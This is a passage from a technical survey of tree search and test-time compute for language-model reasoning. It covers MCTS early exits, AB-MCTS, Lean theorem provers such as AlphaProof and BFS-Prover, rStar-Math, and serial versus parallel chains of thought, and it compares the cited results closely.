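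Negative early exit ends a search that is unlikely to succeed. A chain's score is the product of its step scores, none of which exceeds 1, so adding steps can never raise it. For example, a chain whose steps score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 has a score of about 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.3. If every leaf is below the threshold, further simulations from those leaves cannot produce a chain above it, so the search can stop. Every leaf fell below the threshold on only about 5% of the 500 MATH problems, so Kim and colleagues loosened the rule to ignore branches with a low-scoring first step. The looser rule stops more searches, but it can also stop one that would have succeeded.

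A scheduler then gives the freed computation to other requests, which can run more simulations in parallel. It prioritises requests that have waited a long time and those whose best score is above 90% of the threshold.

Kim and colleagues measured p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on two sets of mathematics problems. Positive early exit reduced p99 latency by an average factor of 1.38 compared with ordinary MCTS, and adding negative early exit increased the factor to 1.49. Reallocating the freed computation reduced latency by a further factor of 1.07, for a total of about 1.6. The largest reduction was a factor of 2.83.

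Extra parallelism did not always help. With Qwen2.5-14B on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, most requests needed few simulations. Running more simulations in parallel delayed other requests, and the server completed 20% fewer requests per second than with early exits alone.

The full system was also slightly less accurate than ordinary MCTS in all four combinations of model and problem set. The losses were 0.5 and 0.7 points on MATH, and one and three problems on AMC23. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to rounding in parallel computation. The losses could be due to chance, but the looser exit rule may also have ended some useful searches.

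Ordinary MCTS already had lower p99 latency than beam search with eight chains, by an average factor of 1.64. It generated fewer tokens, and on a busy server that matters more than how long one search would take on an idle machine. But Cinquin and colleagues found that MCTS generated more tokens than beam search. Which method needs less compute depends heavily on the number of simulations and the beam width.

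### Sharing lessons between branches

Backpropagation changes the scores of a step's ancestors, but the language model doesn't receive those scores as input. It can therefore repeat a mistake in one branch that the evaluator has already detected in another. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds two memories to the search, one for steps that a PRM scores highly and one for steps that it scores poorly. A language model condenses both memories into written lessons, which guide the generation of new steps anywhere in the tree.

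Cheng and colleagues compared this with MCTS-RAG, a tree search that can also retrieve documents. With GPT-4.1-mini, the new method was more accurate on all four problem sets, but by at most 1.5 points on three of them and by one problem out of 30 on the fourth, AIME 2025. With Qwen3-30B, it was more accurate on one set and less accurate on three. Overall, there is little evidence that the two methods differ in accuracy.

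The difference is clearer in the size of the search. With GPT-4.1-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average number of reasoning paths fell from 18.76 to 8.40. This count excludes the work of scoring steps and managing the memories. On a fact-checking set, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, did that work. Replacing it with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter model left accuracy unchanged but increased the number of paths from 10.6 to 14.9.

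When Cheng and colleagues removed both memories, the system still explored only about three paths per problem on MATH and AIME, far fewer than MCTS-RAG, so the memories may not be the main reason for the smaller search. Removing them also lowered accuracy on the hardest MATH problems from about 82% to 77%. The shared lessons therefore seem to help the model write better steps more than they reduce the number of paths.

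## AB-MCTS and the choice between a new answer and a revision

Snell and colleagues divided a budget between revisions and independent attempts in a ratio fixed before each run. Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS) instead decides during the search, one answer at a time, whether to revise an earlier answer or generate a new one. Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Wider or Deeper?* and tested it mainly on programming problems, where it beat independent sampling by one to three points.

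*The Reasoning Depth vs. Width Dilemma* gives a theoretical reason to mix the two. It proves, for a formal model of reasoning with limited compute, that going only deeper and going only wider are both suboptimal. The proof doesn't show how much a mixture gains in practice.

### Whole answers as nodes

In AB-MCTS, a node is a complete answer, such as a finished program, rather than a partial chain as in the previous sections. Each answer is stored with its score and the feedback from running it. The root's children are answers that the model wrote directly from the question. All deeper nodes are revisions, which the model writes from an earlier answer and its feedback. A revision can change any part of the earlier answer.

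Each node in AB-MCTS is a full answer, so the evaluator never has to judge an unfinished chain. A revision can also replace an early mistake. But the search can't save compute by abandoning a chain after its first wrong step. Like other forms of MCTS, it also has to wait for earlier scores before choosing its next move.

### An option to generate another child

A language model can write a different answer every time, so there is no natural limit on the number of children a node can have, and the usual MCTS selection rules work badly in this case. UCT gives an untried child an infinite exploration bonus because the formula divides by the child's visit count, which is zero. If the search could always create another untried child, it would never go deeper.

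Most implementations avoid the problem by fixing the number of children. The standard MCTS that Inoue and colleagues used for comparison adds five children at each expansion. If all five first answers are poor, the search can only revise them.

AB-MCTS gives every node an extra option, GEN, which generates a new child. The search starts at the root and picks either GEN or an existing child. If it picks a child, it moves there and chooses again. When it picks GEN, the model writes one answer, the evaluator scores it, and the search updates its estimates along the path. GEN produces a new attempt at the question if picked at the root, and a new revision of the node's answer if picked further down.

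### One decision with invented scores

Suppose the model has written four programs from scratch and two revisions, and the score is the share of example tests that a program passes. In one version of AB-MCTS, the search describes what it expects from each option with a beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are

α = 0.5 + sum of the scores
β = 0.5 + sum of (1 − score)

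and its mean is α/(α + β).

| Option at the root | Scores so far | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new program | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 |
| Continue from an existing program | 0.7, 0.8 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |

The search then uses Thompson sampling, which draws one random number from each distribution and takes the option with the higher number. Here, the number for writing a new program is higher 20% of the time. Otherwise, the search continues from one of the four existing programs, using further draws to choose which one.

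If the next two revisions failed every test, the second distribution would also become Beta(2, 3), and the two options would be equally likely to be chosen. The method needs no exploration constant like the c in PUCT. With few scores, the distributions are wide and the choice is close to random. As scores accumulate, the method chooses the better option more often.

### Two ways to estimate the next score

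The example follows AB-MCTS-A, which groups all existing children into a single option at first. AB-MCTS-A can use normal distributions instead of beta distributions.

The other variant, AB-MCTS-M, compares GEN with each child separately and fits one statistical model to all the scores below the current node. The model assumes that a score r in branch j has two parts:

r = qⱼ + σ₁ε, with qⱼ = μ + σ₂εⱼ

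Here qⱼ is the quality of the answer at the top of the branch, μ is the average quality for this task, and ε and εⱼ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The constant σ₁ measures how much scores vary within a branch, and σ₂ measures how much branches differ from one another.

A new answer starts its own branch, so both kinds of variation apply to it. If μ is 0.5, σ₁ is 0.1 and σ₂ is 0.3, the predicted score of a new answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the best existing branch has a known quality of 0.8, a score drawn for a new answer beats one drawn for that branch about 18% of the time. When all the branches have scored about the same, σ₂ is small, so a new answer's predicted score is less likely to differ much from theirs.

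### Results against the simpler methods

Inoue and colleagues gave each method 128 model calls per problem, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are sets of competitive programming problems. The search sees the results of the public tests, and a program counts as correct only if it also passes the hidden ones. In ARC-AGI, the model has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another and write the rule as a Python program. Each method could submit two answers to an ARC-AGI problem. These are the results with GPT-4o:

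| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Repeated revision of one answer | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard MCTS | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |
| AB-MCTS-A, normal distributions | 39.1% | 40.2% | 13.0% |
| AB-MCTS-A, beta distributions | 38.7% | 40.4% | 14.0% |

On ARC-AGI, independent sampling scored highest with both models. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 18.6%, and the three versions of AB-MCTS scored between 16.0% and 18.3%. On LiveCodeBench, also with DeepSeek-V3, standard MCTS scored 43.2% and the best version of AB-MCTS scored 43.0%. No version of AB-MCTS was consistently better than the other two.

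AB-MCTS compares better with independent sampling when both are allowed more model calls. When Inoue and colleagues raised the limit on ARC-AGI to 512 calls with DeepSeek-V3, independent sampling began to level off after about 200 calls, while AB-MCTS kept improving and overtook it.

With AB-MCTS, the user also doesn't have to know in advance which simple method suits a task. On three machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench, the best baseline was repeated revision on one, standard MCTS on another and independent sampling on the third. AB-MCTS-M beat or tied the best baseline on two of the competitions and came a close second on the other. However, each result comes from a single run, because testing one candidate could take an hour on a GPU.

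All these comparisons measure the budget in model calls. A revision has a longer prompt than a new attempt because it includes the earlier answer and its feedback, so the advantage over independent sampling would be somewhat smaller with equal compute.

### Choosing among several models

The same mechanism can choose which language model writes the next answer. In the simpler version, the search first selects where to add an answer, then draws a number for each model based on the scores of all of that model's answers in the tree. In the other version, every node has a separate GEN option for each model, so the search can come to favor one model for first attempts and another for revisions.

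Inoue and colleagues tested the second version on the 120 public problems of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, with 250 calls per problem. Independent sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the problems, and AB-MCTS with the same model found one for 27.5%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised this to just over 30%. On one problem that none of the three had solved alone, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a wrong program that o4-mini had written.

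These figures measure coverage. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, the developers' own account, reports that the system solved 19.2% when it had to choose two answers to submit. The test also lacked a baseline that samples independently from all three models. Some of the gain from combining them may come from their different strengths, which would help even without search.

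Sakana AI has since tried the multi-model version on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In *UnMaskFork* (2026), this version overtook a single deterministic answer on coding problems at a budget of 12,288 model evaluations.

### Dependence on test results

AB-MCTS needs an outside score for every answer, and its results can only be as good as that score. Every program that passes all the visible tests scores 1, so the search can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones that pass those tests.

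An independent comparison shows how often this matters. *GraphAHA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AB-MCTS and other methods on two small coding models, with 32 calls per problem. The paper's own search method, also called GraphAHA, extends AB-MCTS with an option to write a plan before the code, and it merges identical programs from different branches. Each cell gives the share of problems solved as judged by the visible tests, then by all tests.

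| Model and problems | Best-of-N | AB-MCTS | GraphAHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 57.3% / 27.8% | 59.0% / 29.2% | 63.2% / 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 26.5% / 13.7% | 27.9% / 14.3% | 31.7% / 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 57.3% / 25.0% | 58.2% / 24.4% | 65.0% / 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, CodeContests | 32.7% / 17.8% | 34.5% / 18.4% | 36.0% / 19.6% |

About half of the programs that passed the visible tests were wrong. On all tests, AB-MCTS beat best-of-N in three of the four cases, by at most 1.4 points, and lost the fourth by 0.6. This agrees with the small gains that Inoue and colleagues found. GraphAHA improved on AB-MCTS by an average of 4.1 points on the visible tests but only 0.7 on all tests, so most of the additional programs that passed the visible tests were incorrect.

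A single number also doesn't show why a program failed. Two programs that each pass 80% of the tests may need very different amounts of work if one has a single mistake and the other has several interacting faults. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a proposed edit, and predict how many further repairs a fix would take. To compare search methods, they had Qwen3-Coder-30B propose three edits for each faulty program and carry out all of them, to a depth of four repairs. They replayed each method on 5,001 of the resulting trees, all of which contained a fix. Choosing edits at random took 16.54 repairs on average, AB-MCTS took 14.59, and the trained model took 11.54.

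The replay doesn't test the main feature of AB-MCTS, because each program had only three possible edits and the search could not generate more. It shows that test scores alone guide the choice only a little better than chance. The trained model's advantage also shrank when other language models wrote the repairs. With 16 repairs allowed, the trained model solved 84.8% of problems on average across eleven such models, and REx, a search that relies on test scores, solved 83.8%.

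*MARTI-MARS²* (2026) criticises AB-MCTS for making too little use of errors even when it revises an answer, because its prompt leaves out details such as error messages. It also reports that, with 100 answers for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, over 95% of the nodes were in the first three levels of the tree. The selection rule explains some of this, since the search has to choose an existing child three times in a row to get past the third level. If it were equally likely to add a new child or choose an existing one each time, that would happen at most one time in eight. A shallow tree may be suitable when new attempts do as well as revisions, but it leaves little room for the long series of repairs that some problems need.

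### Revising single steps inside a tree

Most mathematics problems come without tests to run, and revising a whole solution may miss the one step that is wrong. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models*, therefore put revision inside a search over steps. The model samples several candidates for each next step, and the search selects one using a PRM and a form of the PUCT rule. If the PRM scores this step below 0.9, the model criticises and rewrites it, up to five times. The search keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher, and stops revising early if two rounds bring little improvement. Unlike AB-MCTS, this method applies the same fixed rules at every step and doesn't learn during the search whether sampling or revising works better.

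In one example, the model had to convert the binary number 10101001110 to base eight. It split the 11 digits into four groups of three, which wrongly added a digit. Five revisions of the whole solution did not fix the error. When the model revised only the faulty step, it added a leading zero instead, and the PRM score rose from 0.06 to 0.87. Accuracy depends heavily on the condition for keeping a rewrite, and it fell below that of a single chain when the model always replaced the old step.

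With 16 search paths and a majority vote, the full method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47.2% to 71.4% on the 500 MATH problems. A search over whole solutions, with the same PRM and revision rules, reached 60.4%. The PRM accounts for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 75.2% to 85.6% with a strong PRM, but only to 77.6% with the older Math-Shepherd PRM.

Some of the headline comparisons are misleading. Chang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B outscored a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, 51.5% to 49.1%. But the 51.5% is coverage over 16 paths on multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing raises the score. When the system had to pick one answer, it scored at most 41.4%.

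The next table shows what the revisions add to the tree search. The percentages are again coverage, and the token counts are averages per question.

| Model and problems | Paths | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA Diamond | 4 | 40.9% (9,300 tokens) | 43.9% (25,000) |
| | 8 | 44.4% (29,400) | 48.0% (56,000) |
| | 16 | 49.0% (80,000) | 51.5% (112,700) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 4 | 16.7% (12,700) | 26.7% (54,200) |
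| | 8 | 23.3% (48,700) | 30.0% (231,400) |
| | 16 | 26.7% (155,000) | 36.7% (298,400) |

With the same number of paths, revision always helped, but it also used more tokens. At similar token counts, it had no advantage on GPQA, where search without revision reached 44.4% with 29,400 tokens and search with revision reached 43.9% with 25,000. On AIME, search with revision reached 26.7% with 54,200 tokens, while search without revision needed 155,000 to match it. The AIME result is more promising, but 26.7% is only eight problems out of 30, each figure comes from one run, and Chang and colleagues observed large differences between repeated runs.

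They also estimate the number of arithmetic operations, but the estimate understates how much computation revision adds. Their formula counts one pass through the model's parameters per question, although the model repeats that work for every token. With four paths on GPQA, adding revision to the search multiplies the estimate by only 1.3 but the number of generated tokens by 2.7.

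## Formal proofs and executable mathematics

In the independent test of AB-MCTS, about half of the programs that passed the visible tests were wrong. A proof checker is stricter than such tests because it accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. It can also check each step as soon as the search adds it. But it does not show which of many valid, unfinished proofs is worth continuing, so a prover needs another way to choose.

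### A proof as a tree of goals

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The proof state lists the goals that still need a proof and the facts available for each. A tactic is a command that changes this state. It may prove a goal, rewrite it or split it into subgoals. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new state or an error. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

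Suppose the theorem is that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. One proof uses induction:

```
0 + n = n
└─ induction on n
   ├─ base case: 0 + 0 = 0
   │  └─ compute both sides: proved
   └─ inductive case: 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, given 0 + k = k
      └─ regroup the left side: (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1
         └─ replace 0 + k with k: proved
```

The induction tactic creates two subgoals, and the proof needs both. When several tactics might work on the same goal, one success is enough. A tree with both kinds of branching is called an AND-OR tree.

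*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) explains why searching subgoals separately helps. Tactics usually act on the first open goal, so a prover that keeps all the goals in one state has to finish the base case of an induction before starting the inductive case. An AND-OR search can work on either case and give more effort to the harder one. Some subgoals have to stay together, however. To prove 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number m, a prover must show 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 for the same m.

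### The value of an unfinished proof

In most of the earlier searches, a node's value reflected the chance that the chain could still end correctly. If a tactic creates two subgoals that must both be proved, and their chances of being proved are independent at 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of proving both is 0.27. Averaging the two would give 0.6, which is far too high.

NanoProof and AlphaProof, the DeepMind system whose search it follows, estimate the remaining length of the proof instead. The value of a goal is minus the depth of the proof tree below it. If the search knew these values exactly, they would satisfy

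V(goal) = max over tactics of [ −1 + min over the new subgoals of V(subgoal) ]

The minimum counts as 0 if the tactic finishes the goal. Otherwise, the tactic's value depends on its hardest subgoal. In the example, the base case has a value of −1 and the inductive case −2, so induction gives the theorem a value of −3. Lean's general simplification tactic proves the theorem in one step, which raises its value to −1. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by AlphaProof's co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes the same rule for passing scores up the tree.

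Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, but a valid tactic can still leave a goal that can't be proved. For example, every natural number n satisfies "n ≤ 5 or n ≥ 3". Lean lets a prover commit to proving the first half, n ≤ 5, because that would be sufficient. But n ≤ 5 is false when n is 7, so no later tactic can finish this branch.

In one NanoProof run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to an earlier goal on the same path, so the program discarded them. Finished proofs can also contain useless steps. Kripner and Straka's program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, in one case from 30 tactics to three.

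The software around the checker can also have loopholes. NanoProof found 12 false proofs that passed in Lean REPL, a program for running tactics one at a time, because the program skipped part of the usual check. Lean itself rejects such proofs, so Kripner and Straka now recheck every finished proof as a standalone file. Lean still can't detect when a formal statement mistranslates the original problem.

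### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with the search and training methods of AlphaZero. DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Its network has a few billion parameters, according to *DeepMind's latest*, a 2025 news article. The network reads a proof state, proposes tactics and estimates the state's value.

AlphaProof's search selects a promising goal, samples tactics for it, runs them in Lean and discards those that fail. It then updates the scores further up the tree. AlphaProof can keep a single search tree for the whole theorem, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof can also return to a goal it has already expanded and sample more tactics, which serves the same purpose as the GEN option in AB-MCTS.

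People have written too few Lean proofs to train a system like AlphaProof on those alone. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, and trained on each proof that Lean accepted. It can learn even from a mistranslated problem, by proving or disproving the resulting statement.

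After this training, AlphaProof still had difficulty with the hardest competition problems. Its developers added test-time reinforcement learning, in which the system generates variations of the problem, searches for their proofs and trains on the ones it finds. Before DeepMind had published the details, Rute (2024) suggested why this might help, in a discussion among Lean users titled *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*. Independent attempts share no information, and the branches of a search tree share only their opening steps. Training changes the network, so what it learns from one proof can affect every later attempt.

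People translated the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while the contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions.

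Kripner and Straka list AlphaProof's computation as 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) for translating problems, 80,000 for the main training and 500 per problem for test-time learning. Using 500 TPU-days in three days requires about 167 chips. Because AlphaProof combined tree search with further training, its Olympiad score alone does not show how much either contributed.

### Best-first search without a value network

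Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, asked whether a theorem prover needs MCTS or a value network at all. Their system always extends the unfinished proof with the highest score, which it calculates from the language model's own probabilities:

score = ( log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L ) / L^α

Here p₁ to p_L are the probabilities of the L tactics so far, and α controls the correction for length. With α = 0, the score is the log-probability of the whole path, which falls with every added tactic. A path of two tactics with probability 0.3 each scores −2.4, while a path of eight tactics with probability 0.6 each scores −4.1. With α = 0.5, the scores are −1.7 and −1.4, so the search continues the longer path.

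BFS-Prover trains its model on the proofs it finds, but only for theorems that a simpler beam search can't prove. At each state along a successful proof, it also pairs the tactic that worked with one that Lean rejected, and trains the model to prefer the first.

The system was tested on miniF2F, whose test set has 244 competition and undergraduate problems. The table gives the maximum number of times a prover calls the tactic-writing model on each problem.

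| Prover | Separate value model | Calls per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | No | 205,000 | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Yes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover, 64 searches | No | 77,000 | 65.0% |
| BFS-Prover, 2,048 searches | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 generates whole proofs and uses MCTS, so Xin and colleagues had to convert its budget into comparable units. The counts also leave out calls to value models, which would roughly double the totals for the two systems that have one. BFS-Prover therefore does well for its budget. The table shows that a prover can be competitive without a value network when Lean filters out invalid steps. It does not show that best-first search is better than MCTS, because the provers also differ in their language models and training data.

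Results improved slowly with more search. Five doublings of the budget, from 64 to 2,048 searches, added 5.9 points, or about three problems per doubling.

Its successor, BFS-Prover-V2, improved mainly through more training, as Xin, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025). The researchers gave it about three million formal statements and ran roughly ten million tree searches in each training round. They dropped tactics to which the model assigned high probability, as well as those with very low probability, which were often needlessly complicated. When progress stalled, they reran the current model on all the old problems and trained a fresh model on the cleaner proofs. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 82.4% on miniF2F and the 32-billion-parameter version 86.1%.

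Adding a planner raised the larger version's score to 95.1%. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes a list of intermediate results that would make the theorem easier to prove. Several copies of the prover search for a proof of the first result, and all stop when one copy succeeds. The rest of the proof can then use that result. If the search runs out of budget, the planner revises the list, often by breaking the difficult result into smaller ones. Some of the gain probably comes from the planner's own mathematical ability, since it is a powerful general model.

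### Writing and repairing whole proofs

Another approach is to have the model write an entire proof before running it in Lean. If the proof fails, the model can revise it using the error messages. This needs no search tree, and developers can use a general reasoning model with little adaptation. Xin and colleagues compared their system with several provers of this kind on miniF2F.

| Prover | Method | Attempts | Problems solved |
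|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | Tactic search | Pooled | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | Tactic search with planner | Pooled | 95.1% |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | Whole proofs | 1,024 | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | Whole proofs with repair | 1,024 | 92.6% |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with Lean feedback | Pooled | 99.6% |

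"Pooled" scores count all the problems solved over several runs, without a fixed budget. With repair, Goedel-Prover-V2 matched its earlier score in an eighth as many attempts, though an attempt with repairs takes more computation. Most of the benefit of repeated sampling also comes early. Kripner and Straka cite 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts.

The number of attempts is not comparable with the number of tactic calls in the previous table. If a tactic averages 20 tokens and a whole proof, including the reasoning behind it, averages 6,000, then 2.5 million tactics and 8,192 whole proofs each come to about 50 million tokens. A token from a larger model also usually takes more computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute.

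Tactic search has some advantages. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems that rely heavily on Lean's mathematical library, BFS-Prover-V2 solved 41.4% without the planner, compared with 37.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Seeing the proof state also makes it easy to try a powerful tactic and find out immediately whether it works. BFS-Prover-V2 proved one problem from the 1984 AIME with a single tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof repeated similar calculations for over 2,000 lines.

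### Steps that have to run

Most mathematics problems aren't written in Lean, but a program can still check some of the reasoning. In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each step as a short explanation with Python code. The system runs the code from all the steps so far and drops a new step if it causes an error. This check is much weaker than Lean's. In the train question, for example, the code runs without error whether it adds or subtracts the 25-minute stop.

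The search therefore also needs scores. While generating training data, the system runs MCTS on problems with known answers. It labels each rollout 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, as Feng and colleagues did, and scores each step by averaging the labels of the rollouts that passed through it.

These scores are too noisy to rank two good steps reliably, but they usually separate good steps from bad ones. Guan and colleagues therefore train the evaluator on comparisons. From the possible next steps of one partial chain, they take the two with the highest scores and the two with the lowest, provided that the high-scoring ones lead to a right answer and the low-scoring ones to a wrong answer. For each pair, the training loss is

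−log σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where r₁ and r₂ are the evaluator's scores for the better and the worse step. If the evaluator puts the better step ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it puts the worse step ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13. The evaluator only has to get the order right, unlike a PRM that learns to reproduce noisy numbers.

The researchers repeated this process for four rounds on 747,000 problems. After each round, they trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on the two best correct solutions to each problem and a new evaluator on the comparisons.

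| Round | Model writing the steps | Guide for the search | All problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 236B | Final answers | 60.2% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 7B model from round 1 | Final answers | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 7B model from round 2 | Evaluator from round 2 | 77.9% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 7B model from round 3 | Evaluator from round 3 | 90.3% | 80.6% |

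Part of the increase in round 4 came from running up to 128 rollouts on problems that were still unsolved. Guan and colleagues stopped there because the remaining problems seemed faulty. Of 20 they checked by hand, 19 had an incorrect recorded answer.

### Better training or more search?

The final system solved 89.4% of the 500 MATH problems and 15 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 58.8% of the MATH problems and none of the AIME problems.

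| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, single chain | 58.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Trained model, single chain | 78.4% | 8 of 30 |
| Trained model, best-of-N with an evaluator of whole solutions | 82.6% | 8 of 30 |
| Trained model with tree search | 89.4% | 15 of 30 |
| Trained model with tree search, 64 solutions | 90.0% | 16 of 30 |

Training therefore added 19.6 points on MATH and eight solved problems on AIME, and search at test time added another 11.0 points and seven problems. The searches in the fourth row generated eight solutions per MATH problem and 16 per AIME problem, and generating 64 added little.

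The gain from search depended heavily on the evaluator. Guan and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter model from round 1 and replaced only its evaluator with the one from round 4. Accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%, and the number of AIME problems solved rose from three to 13. Switching to the final step-writing model as well added only 2.4 points on MATH and two AIME problems. The better evaluator was a product of the earlier searches, so search during training also made search at test time more effective.

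To isolate the effect of the training data, the researchers trained the same base model on different sets of solutions. The base model scored 72.4% on MATH and solved three AIME problems after training on randomly sampled correct solutions from the round 3 model. It scored 73.4% and solved four after training on solutions that an evaluator had picked from 32 samples per problem, and it scored 78.4% and solved eight after training on solutions from the tree search. Search produced better training data than sampling, but the experiment does not control for the computation used to produce each set or separate the benefit of cleaner steps from that of covering more hard problems.

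The comparison with best-of-N has similar problems. Both methods choose among the same number of finished solutions, but the tree search tries 32 candidates for every step and uses a different evaluator. AIME solutions averaged about 15,700 generated tokens, so 16 took about 250,000. Guan and colleagues did not give best-of-N the same number of tokens.

Creating the training data also took a lot of compute. The first round took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs. The later rounds ran on 60 A100 GPUs, with rounds 2 and 3 taking three days each and round 4 taking a week.

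These scores were remarkable for such a small model in January 2025. But Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and it scored higher on both problem sets with a single long chain of reasoning. rStar-Math relied less on larger models, taking training solutions from one only in its first round, although GPT-4 also wrote some of its practice problems.

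### What more recent systems disclose

NanoProof, from October 2026, is unusually open, with public data, code and a trained model, whereas AlphaProof's code and data remain closed. Its AND-OR search used a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in 16 runs of up to 512 simulations each. That is far below the best provers, but Kripner and Straka estimate that one full training run and the final test together took about 1/63,000 of AlphaProof's computation. NanoProof also outscored HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, two earlier provers that use the same kind of search, with about 1/90 and 1/7 of their computation, respectively.

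Stronger systems don't necessarily search over tactics. *MaxProof*, a 2026 post by the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes a method that scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Olympiad and the 2026 US Olympiad. The method combines a trained verifier with evolutionary search, which usually means keeping a population of complete candidates, revising the best ones and repeating. This is closer to AB-MCTS than to AlphaProof. Over-optimisation is again a risk, because a trained verifier can accept a wrong proof.

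As part of its work on proofs in ordinary language, Google DeepMind tested a Gemini-based system on the 2024 Olympiad problems without translating them into Lean. In its announcement, the company called the results promising but did not give a score or explain how the system worked, so it's unclear whether the system used tree search.

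## One long chain against many short ones on graphs, CountDown and Sudoku

A theorem prover can work on the two cases of an induction separately, because neither depends on the other. Other problems are harder to divide, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so extra processors save time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra processors help much less. Circuit depth is a common measure of how much of a computation must be done in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) relates it to the time a computation takes when every operation that can run in parallel does so.

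Independent chains of thought are a weak form of parallel computing because they share no information until they finish. On some graph problems, it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long chain. But a long chain that backtracks is not always better, and experiments on CountDown and Sudoku give opposite results.

### Which target is connected to the start?

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a simple task in which a model must decide which of two target vertices (points) in a graph is connected to a start vertex. The model receives the start, the two targets and a list of the edges (connections) between numbered vertices, in random order. The graph consists of two identical, separate pieces with one target in each, so the targets look alike. A path from the start to a target proves that target is correct.

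In the simplest version, each piece is a single path of L vertices, with the start at one end. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a chain of thought gets information about the graph only through queries, each of which reveals the neighbours of one vertex. A model can always solve the task with L − 1 queries by following the path from the start. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, every method is right exactly half the time.

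When L = 20, each path has 19 links. A query gives information about the links at no more than two positions along the paths, so nine queries cover at most 18 positions. This leaves at least one position where the queries give no information about either path's link. The two paths could be swapped beyond that point, and both arrangements are equally likely.

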